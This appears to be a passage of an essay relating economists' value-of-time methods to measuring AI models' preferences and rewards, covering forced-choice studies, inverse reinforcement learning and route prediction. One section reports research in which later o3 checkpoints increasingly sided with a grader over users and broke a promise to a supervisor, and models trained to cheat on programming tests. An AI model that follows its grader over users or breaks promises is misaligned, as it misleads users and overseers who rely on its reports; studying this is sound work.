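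Later models have also produced unequal exchange rates. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a post online by November 2025, used a similar method to compare lives by race and sex, and found only one roughly egalitarian model. Because the method is similar, the post doesn't settle whether the ratios reflect how much the models value those lives.

### Ties and the missing neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of countries depended on forcing it to choose. GPT-4o compared the same 11 countries in all possible pairs on two scales. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale without a middle option, its choices produced a ranking.

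Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, even though its choices as a whole reveal them. On that view, the model gives the neutral answer only to be polite. This is possible, since developers train models to avoid offensive statements. But a person who values two lives equally and has to pick one may also choose based on some slight association, and we wouldn't conclude that she would sacrifice ten people for one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their result doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if the neutral option were available and one country had ten times as many lives at stake. In that case, a model that valued lives equally should stop choosing the neutral option and save the larger number.

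The order of the options raises a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They conclude that answering "A" in both orders indicated indifference, and they count such pairs as 50:50. They support this by showing that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting.

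This is a good reason to average, and the example puts GPT-4o's price for a car between $1,000 and $10,000, a two-sided limit like the traveller's. But if an option's position decides the choice over a wide range of prices, using the midpoint of that range is a convention, and reporting it alone hides how wide the range is.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly when they varied the language (across seven), the phrasing and the option labels, and when they put long passages of software code before the question. This is compatible with the effects of language that Cedro and colleagues found. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can stay high because the model ranks a free apartment above an asteroid impact in nearly every version of the question, whereas an exchange rate depends on small differences between outcomes of similar value. In the invented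 example with a slope of 0.3, a shift of 0.7 in one country's utility changes the rate tenfold but would barely affect the correlation.

### Answers and actions

A model might not act on the choices it states. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save if it could save only one. They compared each answer with the utilities they had inferred from forced choices between the same outcomes. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time.

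That is some evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". The utilities still fail to predict many answers, and smaller models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B's free answers matched its top outcome in 36.6% of cases. The researchers then trained it to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new comparisons. Afterwards, its free answers matched its new top outcome in 30.0% of cases. The training changed many of its forced choices, but its behaviour in open-ended tasks may not have changed as much.

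Khan and colleagues looked for preferences in decisions as well as in survey answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, then asked five models to judge 600 pairs of letters. As with the survey answers, the results depended on the format. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings strongly affected some preferences, most of all the one between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

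The choices in both experiments had no real consequences. Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment came closer to revealed preference, because each model had to start on the task it picked. To measure the gap between stated and enacted preferences, a researcher could ask a model which of two tasks it would rather do, then offer it the same pair in a separate conversation and make it do the one it picks. The researcher should test both orders of the options and otherwise keep the wording the same, so that effects of format aren't mistaken for effects of consequences.

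Even then, the comparison with the traveller would be imperfect. She has £20 less to spend after buying the train ticket. A model that picks a tedious task has to produce more tedious text, but we don't know whether it loses anything by doing so. With the hotel rooms, the user would pay.

### Whose preference is it?

A model's choice may reflect at least three things: its own disposition, which persists whoever the user is; its prediction of what this user wants; or imitation of people's survey answers, which its training text is likely to contain. The prompts in these experiments suggest different interpretations. Yan and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a driver, the hotel study asked for a decision on a user's behalf, and Mazeika and colleagues asked what the model itself would prefer. But a model asked for its own preference may still predict a typical person's answer and give that instead.

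The hotel estimates moved so far when the user changed that guesses about the user clearly matter a great deal. A disposition would stay the same across users, and the best candidate for one is the high value on free cancellation. For the student, GPT-4o's estimate for the club fell to HK$160, well below the HK$411 for human leisure travellers, but its estimate for free cancellation was still HK$370, against HK$115 for people. Llama showed the same pattern. But adding three examples of the student choosing the cheaper room lowered the estimates for cancellation to HK$129 for GPT-4o and HK$164 for Llama, so if this was a disposition, a little evidence about the user overrode most of it.

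GPT-4o may have been imitating people in Yan and colleagues' study, because the survey they used dates from 2001 and the model may have seen it, or its results, in training. If the model had only remembered that drivers value an hour at about $8, its estimate should have stayed near $8 when the prices rose. It didn't, which is evidence that the model wasn't just recalling that figure. But the model could have learned how survey respondents behave, including their tendency to accept higher rates when all the options are expensive. Changing the prices can't distinguish this kind of imitation from a disposition of the model's own.

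An experiment could separate the three readings by changing one thing at a time. For example, an assistant might choose between booking a £10 coach and a £30 train, with a boundary rate of £10 an hour. The experiment could first vary the user. In some conversations, the assistant is told that she recently paid £12 to save two hours, so she values an hour at more than £6. In others, it is told that she refused to pay £30 to save two hours, so she values an hour at less than £15. Neither fact settles whether she values an hour at more than £10, but the first user is more likely to. If the assistant books the train less often for her than for the second user, something other than these limits is influencing its guess. If the limits were instead above £12 for one user and below £8 for the other, an assistant that is estimating the user's preferences should book the train for the first and the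 coach for the second.

Next, the researcher could keep the user the same and make the question look less like a survey, either by placing the two fares within a long booking task or by replacing money and hours with unfamiliar units that have a stated exchange rate. The trade-off should then weaken if the model is imitating survey answers, but persist if it reflects a disposition. Finally, the researcher could make the choice affect the model's own work instead of the user's journey, for example by letting it finish sooner with a less accurate answer. If the same trade-off appears when no user has expressed a view, it is less likely to come from a guess about the user.

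## Does a measured trade-off reveal the reward behind it?

Suppose those tests established that an assistant would itself pay £12 to save an hour. We could predict many of its bookings, but we still wouldn't know what reward produced them. Economists have the same difficulty with people, because a traveller's value of time depends on her income, timetable and alternatives as well as her tastes. Two travellers with very different tastes can therefore have the same value of time.

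### What goes into a value of time

The standard theory comes from Becker (1965) and DeSerpa (1971), and Small sets it out. A person divides her time between work, travel and other activities, and spends what she earns. She chooses the division that gives her the most utility, but she has a limited income and a limited number of hours, and the journey takes at least a certain time. In Becker's simplest version, she can turn any hour she saves into paid work, so an hour is worth her wage after tax. Later versions allow her to like or dislike the hours themselves. Her value of time is then

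v = (μ − U_T) / λ.

Here μ is the utility to her of one more hour in the day, and λ is the utility to her of one more pound. U_T is the utility of an hour's travelling in itself, which is negative if she finds it unpleasant. The formula expresses in money the difference Fowkes described between the worth of the freed hour and the worth of the hour spent travelling.

These invented figures show how the parts combine:

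| Situation | Utility of an extra hour (μ) | Utility of an hour's travel (U_T) | Utility of an extra pound (λ) | Value of time, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 9 | −3 | 1 | £12 |
| After a pay rise | 9 | −3 | 0.5 | £24 |
| Week with a deadline | 15 | −3 | 1 | £18 |
| Ordinary week, pleasanter journey | 9 | 0 | 1 | £9 |
| A poorer traveller who hates travelling | 9 | −15 | 2 | £12 |

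The first three rows describe one person whose tastes never change. Her pay rise makes each pound matter less, and her deadline makes each hour matter more. The last row describes a poorer traveller who dislikes travelling five times as much as she does. The two have the same value of time in her ordinary week because a pound matters twice as much to the poorer traveller.

In the Lyft experiments, the estimated value of time varied with circumstances. Goldszmidt and colleagues put it at $26.71 an hour on weekday mornings between six and ten, and $13.62 on weekday evenings between seven and eleven. Some of that gap may exist because different people ride at different hours. The estimate was $24.42 for customers with business accounts and $19.22 for everyone else. Business customers reacted slightly less to a longer wait, but their estimated value of time was higher because they reacted much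 less to the price, presumably because an employer was often paying. The estimate for business customers is imprecise, so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

The theory also relates the value of time to the wage:

v = w + (U_W − U_T) / λ,

where w is the hourly wage and U_W is the utility of an hour at work in itself. If a traveller earns £15 an hour and values travel time at £12, the formula implies that she finds an hour's work £3 worse than an hour's travel. This holds only if she can choose her hours. Small explains that people who must work more than they want have a higher value of time, and people who can't get enough work have a lower one. The same £12 could therefore come from somebody who minds work and travel equally but can't get enough shifts.

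Extra evidence can separate some of the parts. Small describes how Jara-Díaz and colleagues (2008) used samples from three countries to estimate the value of leisure separately from the value of travel time. The difference between the two shows how much people like or dislike the travelling itself.

### What an AI system believes about its grader

An AI system's choices also depend on both its reward and its circumstances. The booking assistant may buy the £30 train ticket because its instructions require arrival by noon, because its booking tool doesn't list coaches, or because it believes the user's employer is paying. If any of these were different, an assistant with the same reward might book the coach.

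Developers train many systems with a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs, and a system's belief about what the grader rewards is particularly hard to allow for. The system might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Either way, it acts the same whenever the grader rewards what users want, just as two travellers who value time differently make the same choices when the slower route always costs more.

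Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style. If R is that share, the measure of grader-following is

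R(grader prefers the style, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer the style).

A positive difference means the model favours the grader's preference. The documents had to describe what both users and graders want, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model that reads a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test and answer accordingly. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

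Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users, and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on all four sets of programming tasks. The user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which leaned towards the grader to begin with.

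They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. That counts against the explanation that later versions simply learned more from the documents.

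A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke it after learning the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
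| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, but an observer who saw only the 9% would have called it honest.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that its training had taught to cheat on programming tests. For the one built on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one built on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so both models had probably learned something more general than those methods.

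The comparisons between versions are stronger evidence than any single gap. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, every model would seem to favour the grader, but this could not explain why the gap grew. But the evidence of growth comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The two could behave the same in every condition of the experiment.

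### From small changes to large ones

The formula for v describes a change too small to affect anything else in the person's life. Giving up an hour once barely changes μ. But giving up ten hours a day would make each remaining hour much more valuable, and spending most of her income would do the same for each remaining pound.

Suppose a delay of h hours costs a traveller 10h + 2h² pounds. A six-minute delay costs her £1.02, or about £10 an hour. If a researcher offers her £12 an hour to accept six-minute delays, she will always agree, and the researcher might conclude that she would wait five hours for £60. But a five-hour delay costs her £100, so she would refuse.

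Small gives one reason the rate might rise. As the morning goes on, an hour at home typically becomes less valuable to a commuter and an hour at work more valuable. A short journey uses up the least valuable minutes, between her time at home and her time at work. A longer one also uses minutes that are worth more, because she must leave earlier and arrive later.

The second Lyft experiment measured this over a few minutes. Lyft lengthened some waits by at least 60 seconds, others by at least 150 and others by at least 240. A 1% longer wait reduced requests by 0.027% over the shortest range, 0.037% over the middle one and 0.053% over the longest. These figures alone don't prove that a minute became more valuable, because 1% of a long wait contains more seconds than 1% of a short one. Goldszmidt and colleagues therefore combined the waits with the random prices from the first experiment to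 calculate values of time. The value was highest for the longest added wait in every city they could compare.

Customers may also have trusted a distant arrival time less than a near one, but the researchers lacked the data to test this. They point out that their evidence covers waits of minutes, not hours. The experiments show that the rate rises, but not how much a customer would pay to avoid losing an afternoon. Similarly, an assistant that accepts a one-minute delay for 50p might not accept a one-day delay at the same rate, for £720.

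### When no price is high enough

Some choosers follow a rule that they won't break for any amount of money. Suppose a researcher tests whether an assistant will lie to a hotel to get its user a discount, and it refuses at £10, £1,000 and £100,000. As with a survey respondent who never switches, these refusals give only a lower limit on the discount that would make it lie. If the rule is absolute, there is no such discount and no finite trade-off rate to find. A weighted sum of money and honesty can't represent an absolute rule, because if it treated a lie as equivalent to losing £L, the assistant would lie for a discount of £(L + 1).

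No finite set of offers can distinguish an absolute rule against lying from a willingness to lie for a very large offer. Fitting a logit model doesn't help, because when every answer is a refusal, the fit keeps improving as the weight on honesty grows. The estimate then depends on where the software stops.

Risky choices can reveal more. Suppose the same assistant will save its user £5 by sending a hasty message that has a one in a thousand chance of misleading the hotel. If the assistant assigned a fixed cost to misleading the hotel and weighted it by its probability, that cost could be at most £5 × 1,000 = £5,000. But the assistant has refused to lie for £100,000. No single price for misleading the hotel fits both choices, so the assistant must be treating deliberate lies differently from accidentally misleading messages.

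A researcher can also test an apparent rule by changing the model's beliefs instead of offering it more money. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which might have looked like a rule with occasional lapses. After the documents reversed that belief, it usually broke the promise. Offering larger sums might never have revealed this if the model was not trading honesty against money.

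### Inferring a reward from a sequence of actions

So far each choice has been separate, but an AI system usually takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the options for the next. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from such behaviour. The observer records the situations the chooser meets, called states, and the actions it takes in each. The observer also needs a model of how actions lead to new states and an assumption about how the chooser plans. The method then looks for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour the best available, or at least likely.

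Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given way of acting is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that even perfect information about the best behaviour doesn't identify the reward. The difficulty in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument was that the observer didn't know what mistakes the chooser makes, but here the observer can't recover the reward even knowing that the chooser makes none.

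*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards are consistent with each kind of evidence. It puts two rewards in the same class if both would produce the same data. An observer with unlimited data can find the right class but can't tell which reward in it produced the data. If the same actions are best under every reward in the class, a developer who only wants good actions can use any of them.

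One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states where the task ends, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one. Ignoring discounting, suppose we give a traveller 5 points for reaching the station and take away 5 when she leaves it. Her total for the whole journey is the same as before, so her best route is too. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best behaviour in any environment. A developer could safely use the new reward to plan a journey, but anyone who read it as a list of her tastes would think that she was fond of stations.

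A second source of ambiguity can cause real trouble when the environment changes. Suppose we watch an assistant choose between a train that is late on half of all days and a coach that is always on time. We consider two rewards:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Train arrives on time | 8 | 4 |
| Train arrives late | 0 | 4 |
| Coach | 3 | 3 |
| Average for the train when it is late on half of days | 4, so it takes the train | 4, so it takes the train |
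| Average for the train when it is late on three-quarters of days | 2, so it takes the coach | 4, so it takes the train |

Reward A penalises lateness heavily, while reward B ignores it. When the train is late half the time, both rewards give it an average of 4, so the assistant would make the same choice under either one, whatever the alternative was worth. If the train starts running late more often, its average falls under A but stays at 4 under B. If A is the true reward and we had settled on B, we would then wrongly expect the assistant to keep booking the train.

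Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a method can't distinguish rewards with the same averages, and the chances of different outcomes change in enough situations, maximizing the inferred reward may lead to almost any behaviour in the new environment. A developer who infers a reward in a simulator and uses it in the real world takes this risk. The result assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after an action, as it does for a traveller who minds being late. If we knew that the reward depended only on the situation and the action, this ambiguity would disappear.

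Watching the assistant on a second railway with a different record of delays would separate A from B. So would a direct comparison between a punctual train and a late one, since the assistant would strongly prefer the punctual train under A and be indifferent under B. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length determine the reward for every event that can occur, if choices follow the logit model with a known noise scale. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they give only the order of the options and not how far apart they are. When people compare only complete episodes from the starting point, several rewards that differ by potential shaping again fit the choices equally well.

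Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. Suppose a traveller can buy a £30 railcard that takes £5 off each trip. If she doesn't buy it, she may expect to make fewer than six trips, dislike trains, or give little weight to future savings. Li, Yang and Wang (2023) use a model of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* to learn a reward from people's sequences of choices. They first estimate how valuable each action seems to the chooser, including its later consequences, and then subtract the part that comes from the future. In the first step, they have to set the value of one action to zero because choices reveal only differences in value. In the second, they assume they know how much weight the person gives the future. If she is more short-sighted than they assume, they will subtract too much and misjudge the reward.

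### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

The two fields overlap most directly in route choice. A driver's route is a sequence of turns, and planners and map companies both want to predict it. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Zeng and colleagues (2022) that estimating a dynamic discrete choice model is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each stretch of road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and also recorded the turns between roads. Their model gives each route a cost, which is a weighted sum of these features, and assumes that

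P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / sum of exp(−cost) over all possible routes.

This is the logit model with whole routes as the options. Among all the distributions that match the average features of the observed routes, it makes the fewest other assumptions.

On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with about 72% for the fastest route by estimated travel time. The model's route matched at least 90% of the driver's route on 53% of trips, and the fastest route did so on 43%.

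In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied related methods to a worldwide road network with hundreds of millions of segments. They report a 16% to 24% improvement in how well the suggested routes matched the routes people took.

These results are good evidence that drivers care about something besides estimated travel time. An analyst can use the fitted weights to calculate trade-off rates, such as how many extra seconds a driver will accept to avoid a difficult turn. But the rates describe drivers' tastes only if the analyst has the right features and the drivers knew their alternatives. If drivers avoid a narrow street because of its potholes, the model may attribute this to the narrowness and still route people elsewhere after the council repairs the road. Drivers' choices may also reflect habit, passengers' requests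 or the map's earlier suggestions. And if none of the routes has a toll, the data can't show what an hour is worth in money, however well the model predicts.

It is also easy to score well on this measure of success, because most sensible routes between two places share their first and last streets. This partly explains why even the fastest route matched 72% of the distance. The gain of seven percentage points shows that the learned reward improves prediction, but very different rewards can produce similar predictions.

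Rawat describes economics as an "inference culture", whose main task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose main task is to act in it. A map company can take the control approach, because it doesn't need to know whether drivers chose a useful route for the scenery or the smooth surface. A government deciding whether to build a faster road does need to know why drivers chose their route, because the new road will change their options.

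### Does a preference show what is good for the person?

Even a correctly identified preference may be an incomplete guide to what is good for a person. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values. For example, two users may prefer short answers and trade accuracy for brevity at the same rate, one because she is busy and the other because he finds long answers condescending. An assistant that knew their reasons would write differently for each.

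Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common measure. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in music and one in law. If the two were equal to her, an extra £100 a year in law should make her choose law, but it probably wouldn't. A survey that forced her to choose would still record a preference, and an analyst could calculate a trade-off rate from it. They think developers should instead align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

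The best reply is that the alternatives to preferences have their own dangers. A traveller usually knows more about her life than the developer of her booking assistant does. An assistant that overrules her for her own good needs a theory of what is good for her, and she may be unable to correct that theory when it is wrong. Asking what she would choose if she were well informed and had time to think also answers part of the objection without giving up preferences. Negotiated standards depend on preferences too, since people have to decide which standards they can accept.

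This reply is convincing for ordinary purchases, but less so for decisions much bigger than the choices used as evidence. Suppose a nurse always takes a slow night coach because she is short of money. Her assistant correctly infers that she will pay very little to save an hour. When she asks for a ticket, it should probably book the coach. If she asks whether to accept a job with a two-hour commute, an assistant relying on the same rate would treat the commute as a minor drawback. But the rate is low because she needs the money so badly, and the long journeys may be exhausting her. To advise her well, the assistant would need to ask about her sleep and health, which her tickets don't record.
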